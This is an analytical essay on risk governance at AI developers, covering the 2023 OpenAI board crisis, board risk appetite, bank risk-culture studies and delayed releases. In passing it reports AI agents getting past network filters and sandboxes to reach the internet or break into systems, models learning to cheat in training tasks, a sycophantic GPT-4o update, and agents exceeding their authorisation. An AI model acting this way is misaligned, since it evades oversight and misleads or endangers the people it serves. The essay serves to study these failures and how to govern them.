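A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between him and the directors, not because of worries about "product safety or security", the speed of OpenAI's work, or the company's finances. The firm also concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

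Toner said two months later that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Taylor replied by citing the review's finding on product safety, PYMNTS reported. Both statements can be true, because directors can lose confidence in a chief executive over what they hear about safety reviews, among other things, without believing that any current product is dangerous. This fits Toner's sworn explanation, which listed Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight, his "manipulation of board processes" and the concerns that two of his senior managers had raised. McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

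Murati's evidence gives some support to the new board's side. She accused Altman of telling different people opposite things and of undermining her, but described her criticism as entirely about management. Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people for *The New Yorker*, and in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* they describe an accumulation of small episodes rather than a single decisive act. Farrow adds that Altman has defenders, and that Altman does not deny some problems of this kind and attributes them partly to a wish to please people.

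The review is good evidence that the directors were not vetoing a release. It is much weaker evidence on whether Altman's statements about safety were accurate, because OpenAI published only about a page of findings and none of the underlying evidence. Farrow contrasts this with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which led to hundreds of published pages. The committee that received the findings also belonged to a board formed in the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever saw no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he could not judge the investigation itself.

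The witnesses at the trial had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley were defending their votes, and Murati now runs a competing company. Sutskever still had a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7bn, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His criticisms of Altman carry particular weight because damage to OpenAI could cost him money. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose and not whether Altman had misled his directors, so the verdict does not settle who was right about 2023.

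### Why legal power was not enough

The board's legal authority to dismiss Altman was clear. Keeping him out required the cooperation of people whom the board did not control.

The directors began with poor information. They relied on an insider for the case against Altman, and much of it was second-hand. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had thought he knew what had happened with GPT-4 Turbo but later realised he did not. If the directors had published the memo's claims, Altman could have challenged them one by one, and the directors could not have been sure of proving them. The weak evidence may help explain why they said so little in public, though they may also have wanted to protect their sources or follow legal advice.

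Because the directors did not explain their decision, employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and three outside directors they rarely saw. A safety researcher who might have supported the board because of an unapproved test or a false statement about a review had no way of knowing that either was at issue. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", and WilmerHale found that the directors as a group did not expect their actions to destabilise the company.

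Employees also had money at stake, because many held equity that would have lost much of its value if OpenAI collapsed. It is hard to tell how much this influenced those who signed the letter to save the company, since most of the staff probably also cared about their colleagues and believed in their work. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever was not concerned that weekend about losing his own equity. His large stake evidently did not stop him from voting for the dismissal, although he had not foreseen how the dismissal would affect the company.

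Microsoft's readiness to hire OpenAI's staff weakened the board most, because it let employees threaten to leave together and continue much the same work, with plenty of computing power, at a company over which the nonprofit had no authority. Otherwise, employees who resigned would have had to find new jobs or raise money for a new company, and some would have decided to stay.

This could change the right decision even for a director who still distrusted Altman. Suppose, using invented figures, that the director puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from the team's models at 2 in 1,000 under Altman, 1 in 1,000 under a more candid successor, and 3 in 1,000 if the whole team moves to Microsoft. If *m* is the probability that the team moves, dismissing Altman leaves a risk of (1 − *m*) + 3*m*, or 1 + 2*m*, in 1,000. That is lower than the risk of keeping him only if *m* is below 50%. On 17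 November the directors apparently thought a mass departure unlikely. Three days later they had a letter from nearly the entire staff, and the same reasoning now favoured taking Altman back.

Toner's reported remark about destroying the company makes more sense if the staff would then have scattered. If breaking up the team and delaying its work had cut the risk of catastrophe to 0.5 in 1,000, a director concerned only with that risk would have preferred this to the company continuing under either chief executive. But Microsoft's offer made it much more likely that the team would stay together. The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, but the risk it wanted to limit could move to another company within days.

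### Whether a better process would have worked

Many people who accept all of this still blame the directors, who they think had enough power but used it badly. WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, called the process "rushed" and thought this was because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters.

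The directors could have asked for the DSB's records, a request that a board responsible for safety doesn't have to explain, and compared them with what Altman had told them. They could have interviewed Kwon and the others named in the memo. Before appointing Murati, they could have found out whether she would defend the decision. They could also have placed Altman on leave during an inquiry, which would have allowed him a hearing and been easier to reverse than a dismissal.

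However, the directors had a reason to act quickly. Each additional interview made it more likely that Altman would find out, and Sutskever believed that Altman would then stop the discussions. The majority against Altman was also new and narrow. If one of the four had changed their mind, the six directors would have been evenly split. Employees rallied to Altman quickly after his dismissal, which suggests that it was reasonable to fear what he might do with a few weeks' notice.

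The board probably lost its best chance of winning by preparing poorly. If an interim chief executive who believed the board's case had publicly explained a documented false statement about a safety approval, at least some of the people who signed the letter would have changed their minds. Even a careful board might have lost, though, because the staff held valuable equity and an investor was eager to employ them. The episode is weak evidence that boards at AI developers cannot dismiss a popular chief executive, but stronger evidence that they should not rely on dismissal as their main control over risk, since it requires them to prove a case in secret and then win over the whole company in a weekend.

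The directors would have found a smaller dispute easier to win. If they had known about the ChatGPT launch in advance and asked for two more weeks of testing, employees would have had little reason to threaten resignation, and Microsoft little reason to offer them jobs. But nobody told the directors about the launch beforehand, so they could not ask for a delay.

### What changed in reporting to the board

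OpenAI changed how it reported safety risks to its board within weeks of Altman's return. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, a new team would assess dangerous capabilities and send monthly reports to the Safety Advisory Group, which would send recommendations to both Altman and the board. According to The Edge Singapore, Altman and his leadership team could decide whether to release a model, but the board could reverse their decision. Directors would now receive safety advice from staff as well as from the chief executive, and they could stop a release without dismissing anyone.

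When OpenAI published the WilmerHale findings in March 2024, it also announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and additional board committees. The hotline might have let someone report the India test without trusting a director to keep a secret. Altman regained his board seat, and three new directors joined, with experience in philanthropy, law and consumer technology. Campbell testified about her concern that the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024.

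After the crisis, Microsoft also received an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The seat let Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, hear what directors discussed before they acted.

The main changes OpenAI listed in March 2024 did not include a duty to tell directors before every launch. OpenAI later promised briefings before major releases, but that promise might not have covered a "research preview" such as ChatGPT or a partner's test in one country. A rule requiring OpenAI to notify the committee before any new model reaches people outside the company, including through a partner, would have covered both.

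## How appetite passes from the board to the teams that launch models

Engineers and product managers make most of the choices that determine how risky a launch is, often weeks before any director hears about the launch. They set the pass marks for tests, decide which warnings to investigate and work towards a launch date. A board's risk appetite therefore affects a release only if it changes what these people do. They need to know how much risk the board will accept, in terms they can apply to their work, and the board needs to hear their concerns.

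### From a board statement to one launch

The usual method, as Corporate Compliance Insights describes it, is to break risk appetite down into tolerances and then into limits that staff use day to day. The invented developer in the earlier example, whose tolerance requires safeguards to stop 99.5% of attempts to cause a mass-casualty event, can illustrate how this might work.

| Level | Who sets it | Invented example |
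|---|---|---|
| Board statement | Directors | The model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty event |
| Framework threshold | Senior management | A model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen needs stronger safeguards |
| Team limit | Head of safeguards | Fewer than one attempt in 200 gets through |
| Launch checklist | Launch manager | The red team has made 600 independent attempts without a success |
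| Decision on one model | Launch manager and a senior executive | The model launches on Tuesday |

Suppose the red team finishes its 600 attempts on the Friday before the launch, and two have succeeded. Engineers fix the weakness over the weekend. The red team then has time for only 150 new attempts, all of which fail, and the launch manager marks the requirement as met.

But if 150 attempts all fail, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one attempt in 50 would get through. At one in 50, the yearly risk would be about 4 in 10,000, four times the board's limit. The true risk may be much lower, but the company no longer has the evidence that the board's limit requires. The launch manager probably doesn't realise this, because the checklist gives the number 600 without explaining why, and the directors may hear only that red-teaming is complete.

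The company could prevent this by letting only the people who set a limit waive it. The launch manager would then have to ask the head of safeguards, who would see that the shorter test no longer supported the board's limit and take the question to the directors. This rule would sometimes delay a launch by a week over a risk that turned out to be tiny.

Staff can also be more cautious than the board wants. If the head of safeguards asks for 99.9% instead of 99.5% to be safe, the red team needs about 3,000 clean attempts. If the launch manager then adds another margin, the model could be months late because of a risk the directors had agreed to accept.

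The major developers' frameworks do not give a maximum probability of harm, so their staff cannot use one to set pass marks. They still have to choose pass marks and guess how much risk their leaders will accept.

### How staff learn what the company will accept

Chief executives delegate the authority to take risks "overtly or tacitly", as GARP puts it. Written limits are the overt part, and staff infer the rest from what the company spends money on, how it sets deadlines, whom it promotes and what its leaders praise.

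A safety team's budget determines how quickly it can work. Suppose one team has enough people and computing power to rerun a test of 600 attempts in two days, while another needs two weeks. Both have the same checklist, but the slower team has to ask for a long delay whenever it finds a fault, so it will face much more pressure to accept a shorter test.

Testing comes near the end of a project, so if training runs two weeks over and the launch date stays the same, the testers lose two weeks. An executive who announces a launch date may therefore reduce testing without meaning to.

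Pay and promotion tend to favour launches, because a successful product is visible and it is hard to know for certain which incidents a careful tester prevented. Sheedy and Griffin (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, note that people may come to see risk management as a hindrance when times are good. An AI developer could give product managers a reason to want faults found early by tying part of their bonus to how a model behaves in the six months after launch.

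Staff also notice what happens when someone objects. At the Australian bank ANZ, employees repeatedly raised concerns about misconduct in the markets division, but its leaders "did not take decisive action", according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Culture eats compliance for breakfast*. Only 43% of the division's Australian staff believed that senior leaders' actions matched their words. An AI engineer who sees executives ignore a colleague's warning may well keep quiet next time, regardless of what is written in the safety framework.

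Bad news has to pass back up through several people. A tester tells a team leader, who tells the head of safety, who tells the chief executive, who briefs the directors. If each of these four people passes on 80% of serious worries, the board hears about only 41% of them.

Reports that do reach the board may sound less serious than they did at the start. The law firm Mallesons suggests that reports can lose meaning and detail when staff condense them for busy executives. A tester might write that two attempts succeeded and that the team has not fully retested the fix, but the directors might read only "one issue found and resolved". OpenAI's anonymous hotline and its safety teams' contact with the SSC bypass most of these steps.

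### Three lines of defence

Banks commonly divide risk control into three "lines of defence". Sheedy and Griffin define the first as the business itself, the second as independent risk managers and the third as internal audit.

At an AI developer, the first line would be the teams that train, protect and launch a model. They are responsible for its risks because they can change the model and know it best, but they also want it to succeed. The risk managers in the second line would set testing standards, check the results and challenge the launch team. They should not have launch targets of their own. Internal auditors would check whether the other two groups had done their jobs, and would report to the board so that executives could not suppress their findings.

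In the invented example, an independent risk manager should have noticed that 150 attempts were too few. If the risk manager also missed it, an auditor examining a sample of past launches might have found that teams often ticked the box after a shortened test. The auditor would be too late for this model but could stop the habit from spreading.

Extra checks can make people careless if everyone assumes somebody else will catch a mistake. A launch team may test less thoroughly because it expects the risk managers to find any problems, while the risk managers rely on the launch team's results. Banks also have trouble keeping these jobs distinct. In 2021, APRA, Australia's banking regulator, surveyed 18 banks and asked whether people understood who was responsible for what under the three lines. APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture* reports that executives' agreement that people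 understood this varied by 42% between the most and least confident banks.

AI developers have parts of this system, but they often mix the roles. For example, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer has belonged to both the first and second lines. Some members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may also run teams with an interest in the launches they review.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has published scores, apparently from mid-2025, for how five developers organise this work.

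| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner for each key risk | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| People who can advise and challenge management | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Central risk function | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit involved in AI governance | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| System for reporting risk to senior management and the board | 50% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
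| Culture of speaking up | 90% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 75% |

All five companies scored zero for a central risk function, though every large American bank in the research below had some form of one by 2008. OpenAI scored well for its reporting system but almost nothing for encouraging staff to speak up, and a reporting system is of little use if people are afraid to put bad news into it. xAI scored 75% for encouraging staff to speak up, but that doesn't mean an engineer there would feel safe opposing Elon Musk.

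### Evidence from banks

Banks with stronger risk functions did better in the financial crisis. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) studied 72 listed American bank holding companies that together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how much power each bank gave its risk managers and how closely its directors oversaw risk. Four of its six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

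The main measure of risk was a bank's average share price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had falls about 11% smaller in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in the index was associated with falls 5% to 13% smaller. The average fall was 4.7%, so a stronger risk function would have reduced it to between 4.1% and 4.4%. That is a useful improvement, but too small to save a bank that had put all its money into mortgages.

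Cautious banks may have both taken fewer risks and hired stronger risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli found a similar pattern when they compared each bank with itself over time, so permanent differences in culture cannot explain it. Changes in a bank's attitude to risk could still explain part of the pattern, although Ellul and Yerramilli's further tests suggest that these changes do not explain all of it.

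The banks whose share prices fell most during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next decade, and they did not strengthen them any faster. An AI developer that has had a bad incident may likewise keep the habits that led to it. Investors gave banks little reason to change, because stronger risk functions were associated with higher share returns only during the crisis.

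Job titles and committees are only part of what makes a risk function work. Sheedy and Griffin point out that Lehman Brothers had a high-status chief risk officer and still collapsed. They study risk culture, meaning how much priority employees believe their company really gives to managing risk. In 2014 they surveyed three large banks, two Australian and one North American, and received 10,730 anonymous responses from staff in 113 business units.

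Culture varied widely within each bank. The researchers asked staff whether their colleagues ignored, played down or excused risks and breaches of policy, behaviour the researchers call avoidance. At one bank, the share of favourable responses ranged from 33% in the worst unit to 89% in the best, so a board that looked only at the bank's average would have missed its worst units. Staff who saw more avoidance were also more likely to admit to bad behaviour of their own, such as bending the rules to get a job done.

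Senior staff viewed the culture significantly more favourably than junior staff did. *Risk governance, structures, culture, and behavior* (Sheedy and Griffin, 2018), a study of seven Australian and Canadian banks, again found that senior leaders had a more favourable view than staff and were typically unaware of how much avoidance went on. Sheedy's explanation, in Banking Day's *Remuneration the weak link in bank culture*, was that "senior leaders are not getting all the bad news". Employees generally thought their banks' risk structures worked well, except for pay.

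These surveys cannot prove that a better culture causes better behaviour, because the researchers measured both at the same time and relied on what staff told them. At the three banks in the 2014 survey, between 21% and 41% of those invited took part, and they may have had stronger opinions than those who did not. But APRA also found the gap between leaders and staff in a much larger survey. It invited about 165,500 employees at 18 banks, and 42% responded at the five largest banks and 59% at the others. Executives and junior staff gave answers about 8% apart on whether people felt safe to speak up. Three-quarters of executives thought their bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management, while the legal, risk and compliance staff who did much of that work were far less positive.

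Self-interest may explain some of that difference, since most departments want a bigger budget. The executives could also be right that the bank had better uses for the money. But they cannot know whether they are right if staff are hiding problems from them.

The bank evidence only partly applies to AI developers, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured losses to the banks themselves. A powerful chief risk officer who cared only about the developer's own losses would not oppose a launch that mainly endangered outsiders.

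### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to meet the launch date. Before the tests began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party, and staff completed the tests for catastrophic risks in about a week. A member of the team responsible told the newspaper that a week had been enough time, but that it was not the best way to work. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

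The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

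OpenAI's reply is reasonable but incomplete. If software can make 600 attempts to break a safeguard in an afternoon, testers don't need to spend a month on them. But automation helps most with dangers that testers already know how to look for, and people often need time to discover new ones. A board could ask how many serious problems staff found in each week of testing. If staff were still finding new ones in the last week, the testing was probably too short.

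Anthropic faces similar pressure to OpenAI. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that there was a "very clear economic advantage" in having the best model on the market for longer. He also said that more time for testing gave safety researchers more confidence in a launch. Anthropic's prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. When releases overlap, a team that spends an extra month on one model may have to delay the next one or test it less.

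### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a detailed and unusually clear account of how a launch decision can go wrong.

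The problem began in training. OpenAI trains a model partly by rewarding responses that score well on several measures, such as accuracy and safety. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like responses that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

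OpenAI then ran standardised tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model. Some OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy.

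Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions when the measurements looked good. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

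The problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI gave the user trial too much weight. People like sycophantic responses, so the company should have expected good ratings whether or not the model was sycophantic. The ratings were useful evidence that the update would be popular, but almost no evidence against the testers' concern.

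It is harder to say how much weight the testers' impressions deserved. Suppose, using invented figures, that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 40 faulty ones and 190 good ones, so only about 17% of the updates that worried them would be faulty. That is too low to justify cancelling an update, but high enough to justify another week of testing, especially for something that hundreds of millions of people will use. OpenAI seems to have considered only launching or withholding the update, when a short delay to investigate might have been better.

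OpenAI's written risk appetite gave its staff little help. The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harms, so it did not define an acceptable level of sycophancy. A separate document on how models should behave discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had turned this into a limit that could stop a launch. OpenAI's account does not mention the board. The company had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and had not planned to announce it, so it may not have counted as a major release that executives would brief the Safety and Security Committee on.

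OpenAI responded by changing its launch rules. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. These changes give a worried tester a much better chance of being heard, but they leave open who decides whether a worry is serious enough to stop a launch. Managers under pressure could still decide that it is not.

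The company found the fault and reversed the update quickly, which it could do because the model ran on its own servers. Some users may have acted on bad advice by then. The same launch process could have led to far more damage if the fault had caused harm faster or if anyone could have downloaded the model's weights.

### How much computing power and staff safety gets

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". TIME reports that Leike called for a "cultural change" at the company, and that Altman replied, "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it." Leike also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, although less than a year earlier OpenAI had promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four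 years. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he made the criticism before announcing the move.

How an AI developer allocates computing power is one of the clearest signs of what it values, because researchers rarely have as much as they want. When a safety team uses computing time to test a model, another team cannot use that time to make the next model more capable. Executives settle this conflict many times a week, so their choices may be better evidence of their priorities than a policy they revise once a year.

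Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its computing power for AI research goes to safety. In a sample week in July 2026, the share was about 6%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI itself, it was 12%. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. It also cautions that some safety research depends more on people than on computers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

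The 6% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, because OpenAI was promising a share of a fixed stock of computing power, while Anthropic measured a share of one week's research. That week may also have been unusual, particularly if a large training run was under way. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would make them harder to inflate. Anthropic's prospectus, as Hindustan Times describes it, says safety work competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds, but gives no figure for safety spending.

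Directors would learn more about whether safety teams have enough computing power by asking how long researchers wait for it, and which tests they shortened or cancelled because they could not get it, than by looking at the teams' share of the total. Even if that share were accurate, a company could give safety teams 6% and complete every test it needed, or give them 20% and still be unable to keep up with its own launches.

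Anthropic's experience shows how quickly a control can fall behind. Its models learn partly in training environments, simulated tasks that reward them for success, and a badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. Software flags suspicious tasks for people to review. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It froze changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. It also found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed the software's warnings, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

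That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before it could return to its normal work. Employees probably learned more about the company's priorities from this than they would have from a new policy, because they could see that executives were willing to delay products. But the effort largely did not cover the tests that outside companies ran on Anthropic's models, and in July the company disclosed that models in some of those tests had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

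OpenAI moved in the other direction when it disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had created to help ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) attributes this to reporting by Casey Newton of Platformer. Other employees may take such a closure as a sign that the work no longer matters much to their leaders. It doesn't prove that a company is spending less on safety, since the team's members may do similar work elsewhere in the company.

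### What staff think of their leaders

Some employees at AI developers now say publicly that their companies are taking too much risk. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the company and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). The mood inside the companies had already begun to change in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A source told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

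On 24 November 2026 Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said both companies had unreleased models that were hard to control even in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) reports that several sources felt some top executives were out of touch with the danger. Employees also feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

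OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. None of this directly answers the claim that executives underrate the danger.

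The sources may not represent the staff as a whole. Axios did not name the employees, and two companies with thousands of workers could easily have two dozen people who strongly disagree with their leaders. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a journalist than satisfied ones. But employees who agree with the sources may have stayed silent because they feared for their jobs, as the researchers dismissed by OpenAI say their former colleagues do.

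By contrast, the alignment researcher Sam Marks said publicly in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). Some senior people have voiced their fears publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times. Altman has said that even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade would be unacceptable.

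Marks and the Axios sources could both be right. An executive may think that AI is extremely dangerous and still believe that their own company is handling it well. Bank executives rated their own companies' risk management more highly than their staff did. Executives at AI developers may do the same, especially if nobody tells them about shortened tests and dismissed warnings.

An anonymous survey would be a better guide than interviews with either side. An outside body could ask everyone at a developer whether they had enough time to test the last model, whether they felt safe objecting to its launch, and whether managers had acted on earlier warnings. It could give the board the answers broken down by team and seniority. If 90% of executives but only 50% of testers said the last model had enough testing, the directors would know to speak to the testers before approving the next one.

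## What delayed, restricted and cancelled releases show

Staff and executives can be sincere but wrong about their company's attitude to risk. The company's decisions provide separate evidence. Its revealed appetite is the level of risk those decisions show it accepts, whatever level its documents state. If a developer releases one model and withholds another, its limit probably lies between the risks it saw in the two. Developers rarely publish their risk estimates, so outsiders have to work from what prompted each delay, what the company gave up and how the delay ended.

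OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. The more informative cases are from 2025 and 2026, and all come from Anthropic and OpenAI. This does not mean that other developers accept more risk, since they may have had less dangerous models or delayed launches without announcing it.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos

In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready to launch, might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, Amodei told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61bn. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had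 feared, and Anthropic released it.

This case is small but unusually clear, because outsiders know who raised the concern, who made the decision and what ended the delay. Amodei called the decision painful, but a week's delay is minor compared with even a slight chance of helping someone build a biological weapon. He would not launch while the question was open, but we don't know how much risk he would have accepted if the tests had confirmed the staff's fears.

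On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that only selected technology and cybersecurity companies could use Mythos Preview, because it was worried about the model's hacking ability. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the first AI company to restrict a new model in this way, and that OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. Restricting access made particular sense for this danger because a model that finds flaws in software is useful to the people who defend it, and they benefit from having the model before attackers do.

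The restriction lasted about two months. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards, to the public, as Zvi wrote in *AI #172*. The safeguards proved controversial. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet because tests lowered the estimate of what it could do, whereas it released Fable 5 because it thought it could control what people did with a model that remained dangerous. The second judgement is harder to check before launch, since it depends on how well the safeguards hold up against millions of users.

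### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Staff had to stop any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which covered isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's weights. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

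OpenAI acted on the possibility of a Critical designation, which it confirmed only in September. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have kept training and testing the model under weaker controls for several more weeks.

By then OpenAI was also dealing with July's breach of Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of other Astra workloads remained paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first, so capabilities researchers probably waited longest.

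OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" but did not quantify either. It said monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Over a year, that is equivalent to about ten weeks of that activity. Because the monitoring is ongoing, it may well end up costing more than the single two-week pause.

The September pause followed a failure in training on 20 September. An agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent looked for other ways to get an answer, found a gap in the network filter and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

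The agent seems to have done little harm. OpenAI was more concerned about its safety case, which had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Other runs relied on similar controls, so a fault in one control gave the company reason to doubt the others.

OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, in environments with no live internet access. The company abandoned the model that had got online, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour. This suggests OpenAI was not confident that the penalty had fixed the problem, though it may also have lost little by abandoning the model if the run was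 small or at an early stage.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the cost of persistence

On 28 September, during the training pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

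The two qualities conflict because an agent often meets obstacles it could get around by doing something nobody approved. If a file it needs is locked, a lazy agent stops. A persistent one may look for another copy, which is helpful, but it may also use a password it found in someone's messages, which nobody approved. Training that rewards finished tasks encourages both kinds of persistence unless the grader can tell them apart.

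Suppose, using invented figures, that an old and a new model each meet 100 obstacles.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the task with permission | 58 | 84 |
| Gives up | 40 | 10 |
| Exceeds its authorisation | 2 | 6 |

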